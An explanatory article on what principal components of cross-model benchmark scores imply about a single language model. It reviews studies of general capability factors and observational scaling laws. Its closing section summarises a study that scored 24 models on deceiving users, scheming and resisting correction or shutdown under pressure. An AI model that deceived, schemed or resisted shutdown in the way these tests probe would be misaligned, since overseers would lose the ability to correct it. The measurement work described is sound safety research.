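# What Principal Components of Cross-Model Benchmark Scores Say About a Single Language Model

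## How a table of scores becomes a component, and what can be read into it

Researchers compare large language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many models now have scores on the same benchmarks, and these scores tend to be correlated. A model that beats most others on graduate-level science questions, for example, usually beats most of them at programming too. Principal component analysis condenses many correlated measurements into a few weighted sums, called principal components. When researchers apply it to benchmark scores, the first component often accounts for most of the variation between models.

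*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), for example, tested language models on eight sets of tasks that measure ability in Danish. One component explained 75% of the variation in the results, and the paper concluded that a "general factor of Danoliteracy" exists. Readers could easily go further and infer that each model contains some amount of a general ability, and that this ability produces its scores.

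Charles Spearman took a similar step in psychology in 1904. He observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern now called the positive manifold, and proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this inference as routine in the study of individual differences, where researchers find positive correlations and explain them by an underlying attribute such as intelligence, depression or leadership. But the 75% comes from comparing models with one another, so a conclusion about a single model needs additional support.

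### From scores to a component

A score matrix is a table with N rows, one per model, and K columns, one per test, in which each cell holds a model's average score. Real tables have gaps. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a snapshot of a public leaderboard in which only 96 of 548 rows had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks with 42% of the cells filled, and ran the main calculation on the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were missing fewer than 1% of their scores. They filled each gap with an average, fitted a component, replaced the guess with the value the component implied, and repeated the fitting and replacement until the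 guesses settled. Cells filled this way agree with the component by construction, which matters little when fewer than 1% are missing but would matter a great deal if 58% were, as in Krakauer's table.

The analyst then standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise, tests scored in large numbers would dominate. For example, one of Zhu's benchmarks is scored with an Elo rating, as in chess, while most of the others are scored by the fraction of correct answers. Ruan and colleagues only subtracted the mean, because most of their scores already lay between 0 and 1. As a result, tests on which models differ widely counted for more in their components.

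Standardising also removes the overall level of scores on each test. If every model gained ten points on a test, the standardised table would not change, and a test on which all models score the same has no variance to contribute. A component therefore reflects only differences between models, and an ability they all had to the same degree would not show up in it.

The analyst then computes the correlation matrix R = ZᵀZ/(N − 1) from the standardised table Z, with an entry for each pair of tests. In Zhu's data, every pair correlates positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79.

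The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, among all sums whose squared weights add to 1. Its weights form the leading eigenvector of R, the list of numbers v that satisfies Rv = λv for the largest λ. This λ, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the weighted sum. The second component has the most variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on down to the K-th. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add to K, and the first component's share of the variance is λ₁/K. Zhu's first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of 12, or 79.4%.

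A model's score on the component is the sum of its standardised test scores, each multiplied by the test's weight. A test's loading expresses how strongly the test is tied to the component, but conventions for calculating it differ. Krakauer uses the weights themselves, which run from 0.44 to 0.46 on the five benchmarks. *Factor analysis, sparse PCA, and Sum of Ranking Differences-based improvements* multiplies each weight by the square root of the eigenvalue, which for standardised scores gives the correlation between the test and the component. Krakauer's first eigenvalue is 4.50, so this second convention would give loadings of roughly 0.93 to 0.98. A reader who mistakes 0.45 for a correlation will think the tests are far less alike than they are. Because the weights are nearly equal, the component score is close to a plain average of the five standardised scores.

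### What the share of variance measures

Take K tests that all correlate with one another at the same positive value r. Every row of the correlation matrix then holds a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r. Equal weights form an eigenvector, because multiplying the matrix by them returns the same weights times 1 + (K − 1)r. That is the largest eigenvalue, and the remaining K − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. Hence

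share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K = r + (1 − r)/K

With eight tests and r = 0.77, the eigenvalue is 1 + 7 × 0.77 = 6.39, which is about 80% of the total variance of 8. Real correlations are uneven, but the formula still comes close. For Zhu's twelve benchmarks, which have an average correlation of 0.79, it gives 81%, while Zhu found 79.4%.

When eight tests correlate fairly evenly, "the first component explains 80% of the variance" and "the tests correlate at about 0.77" are nearly the same statement. The percentage doesn't show why the tests correlate, although the word "explains" suggests that it does. Its minimum for eight tests is 12.5%, which occurs when they are uncorrelated, and a modest correlation of 0.3 raises it to 39%. For human test batteries, Krakauer puts the usual share at 40–60%. With a dozen tests, 50% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.45.

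### Components, factors and chance

The term (1 − r)/K in the formula comes from variance that the tests do not share. A principal component captures both shared variance and variance specific to one test, such as that caused by an odd answer format or a batch of wrong answer keys. Factor analysis separates these with the equation z = Λf + ε, where z is a language model's list of standardised scores, f is a short list of unobserved factors, Λ is the table of loadings and ε is a remainder specific to each test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that principal component analysis amounts to the same equation with ε set to zero, apart from a restriction on the loadings.

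In the example with r = 0.77, a one-factor model assigns 77% of each test's variance to the factor and 23% to the test itself. The component's share is 80% because it also includes a little test-specific variance. At r = 0.3 the gap is wider, with 39% for the component and 30% for the factor.

Percentages from the two methods are easy to confuse. Zhu's 79.4% is a share of all the variance. Zhu also fitted three factors, the largest of which holds 74.5% of the common variance, the part that the tests share. With a single factor, that figure would have been 100% by construction. The largest factor's share rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one row per base model, which cut the complete table from 96 rows to 89. Such a large change from removing seven rows suggests that the estimate is imprecise. An analyst who extracts several factors must also choose a rotation, because many sets of axes fit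 the correlations equally well, and the names people give the factors depend on that choice.

How many components or factors to keep is a separate decision. The Kaiser rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, which means they account for more variance than a single standardised test does. Practitioners have long complained that the rule keeps too many factors when there are many weakly correlated variables, and too few when there is a small number of variables with a clear structure. This complaint prompted Akama and Husnaqilati (2022) to work out how the rule behaves in large tables of equally correlated variables.

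Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with thresholds computed from random data. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same N and K and computes their eigenvalues. The threshold for each position is the eigenvalue that only 5% of the random tables exceed. Starting with the largest, the analyst keeps components until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed its threshold. For Zhu's 96 rows and twelve columns, the first two thresholds are 1.79 and 1.57. The first real eigenvalue, 9.53, exceeds its threshold and the second, 0.91, does not, so Zhu kept one factor. On the same data, four factors are best by the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters.

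Some researchers shuffle the real scores instead of generating random ones. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the first component of a table with 14 rows and 950 metrics explains 80% of the variance, compared with 9% after shuffling. Even with shuffled scores, the first component must explain at least a thirteenth of the variance, or about 7.7%, because a table with 14 rows has at most 13 components.

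A component that passes parallel analysis is unlikely to have arisen through sampling error among unrelated tests. This was seldom in doubt for benchmark scores, and parallel analysis does not rule out any other explanation of the correlations.

### Six readings, from the weakest to the strongest

People use the same component to support claims of very different strength. The table orders these claims by how much they imply about a single model.

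| Reading | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The component condenses the scores of these models on these tests | The score matrix and a comparison with chance |
| Predictor | A model's component score predicts results that the table lacks | Accurate predictions of scores left out of the calculation |
| Recipe differences | The component marks a way in which training recipes differ | Records of data, compute and training methods, or models built to differ in one ingredient |
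| Change reading | Tests that load on the component move together when someone trains or alters a single model | Experiments that change one model and repeat the whole set of tests |
| Disposition reading | The component corresponds to a stable tendency of one model across situations | Repeated measurements of one model in varied situations |
| Mechanism reading | The component corresponds to a process or part inside each model | Identification of that part, and interventions on it that shift scores in the pattern of the loadings |

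Krakauer calls the summary "psychometric *g*", a statistical regularity, and distinguishes it from "psychological *g*", a causal entity that would explain the regularity. Kearns sees limits even in the summary, doubting that language models form a population that can be sampled as psychologists sample people, because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests and the stock of models changes quickly.

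Predicting hidden scores is a stricter test, because the predictions can be wrong. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work, the plain average of the remaining scores accounted for 77% of the variance. Three factors raised this to 81%, even though parallel analysis had supported only one. The factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods but worse with methods based on decision trees. A second dimension can therefore be somewhat useful for prediction even when it is too weak to pass parallel analysis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number, which predicts benchmark scores well overall but doesn't capture the ways some models specialise. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a one-component fit misses the actual scores by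 about three times the typical measurement error. A component can still be a good predictor despite these limits, but it need not be a cause of the scores.

A training recipe is everything that goes into making a model: data, compute, architecture and the later training that shapes its answers. Ruan and colleagues lean towards this reading when they estimate how efficiently each model family turns compute into capability. A family is a set of models that one developer builds at different sizes by much the same recipe. If developers who spend more on training get models that do better at everything, the tests will correlate across models. The component then describes how developers build models, which can be important.

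The change reading is about a single model. Suppose algebra and translation both load at 0.9 on the component. If the change reading is right, extra training that raises a model's algebra score should also raise its translation score. If only the algebra score rises, the reading is wrong for that kind of training, even though the original table and its component are unchanged. Comparing additional finished models therefore can't replace the training experiment.

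The disposition reading matters most for propensities, things a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as agreeing with a mistaken user. A score matrix holds averages, and a high average may come from a steady tendency or from extreme behaviour in a few situations. Distinguishing the two requires results for each situation.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a discussion of psychological measurement, argues that an unobserved variable can cause an individual's responses only if it exists within that individual. The mechanism reading therefore assumes that such a variable exists inside each model. If the variable is the common cause of the scores, tests should also stop correlating among individuals who have the same amount of it, a property known as local independence. Researchers can check this for models with a factor analysis of the score matrix, but a good fit would not show that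 the variable exists inside any of them. To show that, someone has to find the corresponding part of the network and alter it.

A later reading does not necessarily include the earlier ones. Algebra and translation may improve together because the new training data contained exercises in both, even if the model has no part that serves both. A steady tendency may also arise from many parts at once.

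### Three kinds of variation within one model

Evidence about a single model requires variation within that model, which researchers obtain in three ways. Each produces a table whose columns are still tests but whose rows all belong to one model. The correlations in this table are the within-model structure, which may differ from the between-model structure unless a strict condition called ergodicity holds.

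*Repeated runs and prompts at fixed weights.* A model's scores vary even when its weights, the numbers in the network set by training, stay fixed. This is because models usually generate words partly at random and because the wording of a prompt matters. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted benchmark results. Many models also offer several levels of reasoning effort. Zhu's leaderboard gives each level its own row, so a table meant to compare models also includes a little variation within them. Repeated runs and prompts are the natural data for the disposition reading, because the model stays the same while its circumstances change.

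*Checkpoints of one training run.* Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and each checkpoint can be a row in the table. Most scores rise as training continues, so most tests will correlate, and a large first component may reflect little more than the amount of training. Correlations between the tests' gains from one checkpoint to the next are more informative.

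Some researchers compare altered versions of one base model, which they make by training it further or by interfering with the network directly. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) disturbed a fixed model at graded strengths and recorded how far its capability scores moved from those of the original. It also reports a principal component analysis in which two components explain 82% of the variance, but the data are judgements of how much each benchmark task draws on seven capabilities, so that figure describes the tests, not differences between models or between versions of one model.

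Altered versions of a model give the most direct evidence about the change reading, but the results depend on which alterations the experimenter chooses. Further training on mathematics may change a few scores, while crude damage to the weights lowers nearly all of them and so makes nearly all tests correlate. Such damage is poor evidence for a common mechanism, because a network can fail at everything for many reasons. An experiment to test the mechanism reading has to alter one identified part of the network and leave the rest unchanged.

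## Components of capability scores and observational scaling laws

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that one dimension accounts for more than half of the variation in models' scores on capability tests. They disagree about how many more dimensions to keep. They describe the dominant one sometimes as a useful summary of the scores and sometimes as an ability that produces them.

### The first factor studies

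In 2023, David Ilić published an early analysis of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests. Ruan and colleagues report that a single factor explained 85% of the performance. Ilić called it a "general intelligence factor" in the paper's title. The term comes from Spearman and carries the idea of a quantity inside each test-taker, which is the mechanism reading.

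In the same year, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, which covers question answering, summarisation, reasoning and plain next-word prediction. The correlations between tasks were largely positive, with a mean of 0.56. Burnell and colleagues chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and together these explained 82% of the variance. They named the factors after the tasks that loaded on them: comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The factors were correlated with each other. For example, the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51.

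The model fitted the data poorly, as expected with 29 cases. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted the tasks into much the same three groups.

The published factor scores show that the result depends heavily on a few models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, each with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), score 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, and no other model scores above 1.04. These two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scores −4.00 and alone accounts for 56% of the variance. The reasoning factor therefore mostly separates one developer's two best models from the other 27. This is at least as consistent with differences in the models' recipes as with a claim about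 how all 29 models work.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that models "might share a common underlying cognitive structure", which is the mechanism reading. They also infer that a change that improves one ability might impair another, which is a version of the change reading. Their evidence is that models with instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow instructions) scored higher on reasoning (r = 0.44) and lower on language modelling (r = −0.50). But this evidence comes from comparing different models, which also differ in size, developer and release date. They propose collecting more data by altering models and testing each version on the same tasks.

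Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac returned to the subject in 2024 with *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many were slightly modified copies of one another, and removing these and other unsuitable entries left 591. All twelve tests correlated positively with one another, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries. However, nine of the tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, so some of the correlation may reflect a shared format. Three of these nine, which measured knowledge of different subjects, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99.

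Measurement error may also explain part of the gap between models and people. Random error in two tests weakens the correlation between them. The benchmarks have little random error, with a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no error. Ilić and Gignac think the subtests of a standard human intelligence test have a reliability of perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing the human correlation by that reliability gives the correlation expected from error-free tests, about 0.61, which is still below the models' 0.73.

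Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath a general one, as in a leading theory of human abilities, but that model did not produce a usable solution. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. Their final model has a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading tests, and three extra correlations between particular pairs of tests. The general factor explains 65.6% of the total variance. Because they adjusted the model to the data, its good fit is weaker support than if they had specified it in advance.

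They called the factor "artificial general ability" because they doubted that it deserved the name intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier that an intelligence test must pose problems that are new to the test-taker. Language models learn from so much text that a high score may show only that a model has learned the material, which Gignac and Szodorai called "artificial achievement". The 2024 study leaves open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement. It also notes that the tests included no spatial problems, which a battery for general intelligence should have.

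Correlations between tests cannot settle this question, because a model would do better on all twelve tests if it had learned more about every subject or if it were better at solving unfamiliar problems. Ilić and Gignac still suggest that models may share "a common underlying efficiency in processing information", which is again the mechanism reading. They also found that the general factor correlates at 0.54 with the number of parameters, so part of it varies with a known difference between recipes.

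### Newer models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the exercise with newer models. They applied principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis, to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

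Haznitrama and colleagues call this strong evidence for a "general capability" factor and conclude that many benchmarks "measure the same underlying construct". The summary reading is enough if the point is that the tests are redundant, because that requires only that the benchmarks rank models in much the same order. But the phrase "underlying construct" suggests a common cause, which the factor analysis doesn't show.

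Their own experiment illustrates how such a finding depends on the choice of tests. They adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated closely with the average of ordinary benchmarks (r = 0.86). But one of the tests, a picture version of Raven's matrices in which the task is to complete a visual pattern, hardly correlated with that average (r = 0.09). With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result is only weak evidence that visual reasoning lies outside the general factor.

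Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, measured the correlations between benchmarks directly. It selected benchmarks so that every pair had scores for at least five of the same models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test and a mathematics test therefore rank models almost as consistently as two coding tests do, although five models are very few for estimating a correlation.

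This agreement is Epoch AI's stated reason for building the Epoch Capabilities Index to capture "a single capability factor". The index combines 41 benchmarks into what Epoch AI calls a "general capability" scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and differs from principal component analysis, because it assumes a single dimension from the start. It fits the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

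Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method also works when most scores are missing. The original fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

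The capability numbers also predict a model's "time horizon", which the research group METR estimates from how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of this horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both figures and keeping the rest for validation. The line accounts for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85).

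These results support the summary and predictor readings. They are not evidence that only one dimension exists, because the equation assumes there is only one. The paper mentions a component analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, which the analyst called "Claudiness".

The table lists the main analyses, including the principal component analysis by Ruan and colleagues, whose equations appear further below.

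| Study | Models and tests | Method | Share of variance | Reading that the wording implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis with three correlated factors | 82% for all three | Mechanism and change |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor plus one narrower factor | 66% for the general factor | Mechanism |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 tests | Principal components of centred scores | Nearly 80% for the first, about 97% for three | Predictor and recipe differences |
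| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 tests | Principal axis factoring | 75% for one factor | Summary, leaning towards mechanism |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models, 38 tests | S-shaped curve with one assumed dimension | Not applicable | Summary and predictor |

### Why the number of factors differs

One analysis may report three factors and another a single factor even when the correlations between tests are similar. For K tests with an average correlation of r, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is at least 1 + (K − 1)r. Burnell and colleagues used 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must hold at least about 58% of the variance. An analyst who kept only that component could have reported a general factor from the same data.

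Analysts also use different rules to decide how many dimensions to keep. The Hull method favors extra factors that clearly improve the fit, whereas parallel analysis tends to keep fewer factors when the first is very large, because little variance is left for the second. Ruan and colleagues kept three components because three covered about 97% of the variance and usually gave the best predictions.

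The method also affects the percentage. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests have an average correlation of 0.73, so the first principal component of their table must account for at least 75% of the variance. Their general factor accounts for 66%, because their model assigns some of the variance to individual tests and some to the narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

The choice of tests determines which dimensions can appear. HELM includes several tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text, and these formed the language-modelling factor. Instruction tuning may make a model worse at this prediction while making it better at answering questions. A table of scores on only questions and problems would not show that decline. Adding several near-copies of one test can also create a separate factor, as may have happened with the knowledge tests in the study by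 Ilić and Gignac.

The range of models also affects the correlations. Epoch AI points out that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024. The rankings of models released so close together can differ more from one test to another.

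Even with the models and tests fixed, an analyst can divide the variation in scores in different ways. Ruan and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows a test to contribute to a component only with a positive weight. It gave different components, which they thought were easier to interpret. Two of these were correlated, whereas principal components are always uncorrelated. If the components were parts of the models, the choice of method would not change how many there were or what each one did.

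### The equations of observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers usually fit one by training several models of different sizes with the same recipe, which is expensive. Existing models are hard to use instead, because two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of very different quality. Ruan and colleagues proposed replacing compute in the formula with a model's component scores. They call the result an observational scaling law because it relies on existing models rather than newly trained ones.

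They collected 77 base models, meaning models without instruction tuning, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and a multilingual task. Three equations connect the benchmarks, the training compute and the result to be predicted:

B_{i,m} ≈ γᵢ · S_m

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

In the first equation, B_{i,m} is the score of model m on benchmark i, and S_m is a short list of numbers that describes the model's capabilities. The list γᵢ gives the weight of each capability on that benchmark. This is the component model from the previous section, with S_m as model m's component scores. The first three components explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues named the three "general", "reasoning" and "programming" capability.

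The second equation relates capabilities to training compute C_m, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). For example, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its compute was about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Each model family f has its own slope θ_f and starting point ν_f, which describe how efficiently its recipe turns compute into capabilities. Because the equation uses the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute within a family should raise a given capability by the same amount.

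The third equation predicts a new result E_m, such as the error rate on a test outside the original eight. The inverse logistic function σ⁻¹ maps the range from 0 to 1 onto an unlimited scale, so a straight line in S_m becomes an S-shaped curve in the error rate. The weights β and the constant α are the same for all families. Substituting the second equation into the third gives an ordinary scaling law for each family, with slope β · θ_f.

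The equations can also express any model's predicted result as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to reach it, which allows comparisons across families. Ruan and colleagues plot this "Llama-2-equivalent" compute on the horizontal axis of their graphs.

Two model families in their data show why θ_f needs more than one number. In Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag rises from 27% for the smallest model to 70% for the largest, while the score on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, falls from 48% to 33%. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5, HellaSwag accuracy rises from 49% to 86% and the TruthfulQA score rises from 38% to 60%. A single component that increased with size in both families could not reproduce this, because the TruthfulQA score would have to move in the same direction in both. With three components, the two families can move in different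 directions through the same space.

### What a comparison within a family shows

Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, the first component rises nearly linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. The fit was generally weaker for the second and third components. They describe the components as directions in which capabilities "may naturally vary as a function of scale". This description fits the recipe-differences reading because it concerns how models built at different scales differ.

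A trend within a model family is a comparison between models. The Llama 2 family in the data consists of three networks, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained separately. The line through them doesn't follow one network as it learns, and the correlations between tests along that line describe how scores vary between models. Comparing models within a family is still better evidence about the effect of scale than comparing them across developers, because it holds many ingredients roughly constant, such as the kind of data and the training method.

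Several families also have very few members. A straight line fitted to three unrelated points has an R² above 0.9 about one time in five. The same pattern in many families is unlikely to be chance, but three sizes provide little evidence that the relationship is linear. Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict large models from the compute of smaller ones in the same family. They concluded that this usually takes at least five models, and that success still depends heavily on the case. Predictions for both the Qwen1.5 family and Meta's OPT family were accurate on one of two tasks and inaccurate on the other.

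*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a partial check with a different capability measure. It estimated how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute in three generations of Llama models, using four models from each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the paper could not explain why the last, for Llama 3.1, was lower. The differences support giving each family its own slope, although four models per family leave a lot of uncertainty.

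### Predictions for models left out of the fit

To test the third equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones. They normally fitted it to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and tested it on the other 30. Four of the predicted tasks tested "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from the inputs, because the prediction would otherwise have been trivial.

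Predictions from the components were much more accurate than those from training compute or model size. The apparent jumps in ability also followed smooth S-shaped curves. A steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump when only a few models cover a wide range of scales.

Ruan and colleagues also tested their method on agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. They used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and left out the top 10% of models on each. These included GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. A formula fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted the held-out scores, across a performance gap of more than 10%. This is impressive for so simple a method, but the test included very few models. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

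The prediction of GPT-4's agent score was based on GPT-4's own results on ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, so it was made after the model existed. An ordinary scaling law could not have been applied because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the observational method needs only the benchmark scores.

The method also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, would improve the GSM8K performance of stronger models. This gain grew strongly with scale. The gain from self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and combines their answers, showed a weaker trend.

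The strongest evidence against overfitting comes from tests on models released after the formulas were published. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas for the emergent tasks remained accurate. Ruan and colleagues called the predictions of GSM8K scores without chain-of-thought "a bit off", but these were still better than predictions from compute. They also fitted new formulas for three harder benchmarks, which again predicted larger models' scores better than compute did.

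Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, adapted the approach to a different problem: predicting the scores of a large model before anyone trains it. The equations of Ruan and colleagues make this difficult, because each family has its own slope, and estimating a slope takes several models. Sloth gives all families the same slopes and lets only their starting points differ. Its equation for skill k of a model from family i is

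θ_{ik} = α_{ik} + β_{k1} log s + β_{k2} log t + β_{k3} (log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The starting point α_{ik} absorbs everything else about the family's recipe, such as the quality of its data, and one model is enough to estimate it. A second equation turns the skills into benchmark scores, much as loadings do in factor analysis. The product term allows the effect of size to depend on the amount of training data.

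Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on twelve benchmarks, leaving out one model family at a time. Its average errors were similar to or lower than those of a comparison method that also used size and token count. Their data contained 30 families, or 53 when base and instruction-tuned versions count separately.

The shared slopes make the method practical but also restrict it. TruthfulQA scores fall with size in Pythia and rise with size in Qwen1.5, and in Sloth only the product term could produce such a reversal. It could explain this one because the Pythia models trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the Qwen1.5 models on 2.4 trillion or more. If the reversal had some other cause, such as a difference in the kind of training data, Sloth could not capture it.

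Maia Polo and colleagues assume that performance is "driven by" a small number of latent skills, wording that fits the mechanism reading. But as in factor analysis, choosing a different rotation changes the skills without changing the predictions.

### Why accurate predictions do not require a mechanism

The third equation works only if a new model's scores are related to one another in roughly the same way as the scores of the models used for fitting. This can happen for many reasons, such as a single ability inside each model or a habit among developers of improving training data for mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time. The prediction would be equally accurate in both cases.

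A benchmark can have a large fitted weight in predicting a task without explaining performance on it. Ruan and colleagues found that HumanEval has a large weight in predicting agent scores, and concluded that programming ability drives agent performance. This is plausible because many agent tasks involve code, but the same procedure gives strange results elsewhere. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd, a multilingual test of language understanding, has the largest weight at 34.27. HumanEval is second at 20.39, while Winogrande, an English test similar to XWinograd, has a weight of −7.96. XWinograd's coefficient is larger than HumanEval's because its scores vary over a narrower range, but even after adjusting for this, the two tests count about equally.

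Few people would conclude from this that models subtract by using their knowledge of several languages, or that understanding English sentences makes them worse at arithmetic. When inputs are strongly correlated, a regression can divide the weight among them in many ways with little effect on its predictions. The programming result may still be right, but confirming it would take an experiment, such as improving one model's programming and measuring whether it performs better as an agent.

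The same data provide something close to a test of the change reading. Meta made the CodeLlama models by training Llama 2 further on a large amount of code. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 13% to 34%. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and three other tests fell, with MMLU dropping from 44% to 31%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, HumanEval rose from 30% to 55% and the same six scores fell. Across the 77 models, the first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, and models that score higher on one tend to score higher on the rest, but further training on code raised each model's programming score while lowering the other six.

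The observational scaling law can accommodate this because it treats CodeLlama as a separate family and calculates its components from its new scores. It does not depend on the assumption that the old scores would have risen together. This flexibility is useful for prediction, but it also means that an accurate prediction for CodeLlama would not be evidence for or against the change reading.

The distinction matters for one use that Ruan and colleagues propose. They suggest that the first component could be a good "optimization target for pretraining", so that developers could try changes to data or architecture on small models and keep those that raise it. Those developers would be relying on a form of the change reading, because they would expect a higher component score to bring better results on many tests. The CodeLlama case shows how this could mislead them. In the smaller model, the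 programming score more than doubled, but the average of the seven scores fell by about 5 percentage points. A developer who looked only at such an average would have rejected the change.

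## Components of safety and personality scores

Researchers now apply component analysis to propensities as well as capabilities, using scores for whether models deceive users, refuse dangerous requests or accept being shut down. The results are less consistent than those for capability scores. Depending on the tests and the models, researchers find one dimension, several or none.

### A general alignment factor in 24 models

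*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine providers on 37 behaviours related to alignment (whether a model acts as people intend). The behaviours fall into six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction and shutdown) and scheming (covertly pursuing goals). The 904 scenarios put models under pressure, often over several turns. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and answers the model's objections by citing Uber's early losses and then past fundraising success. The model passes if it sticks to its assessment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

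Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, with a mean of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. All but one behaviour loaded positively on the first component, which Petrova and Burden call a "general alignment factor" and compare to *g*.

The mean correlation of 0.54 implies most of this result. With 37 tests, the first component's share of the variance must be at least (1 + 36 × 0.54)/37, or about 55%. Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, which measures how consistently a set of tests ranks the same cases. For standardised scores, alpha equals 37 × 0.54 divided by (1 + 36 × 0.54), which is 0.978. The share of variance, the alpha and the mostly positive correlations are therefore nearly the same finding.

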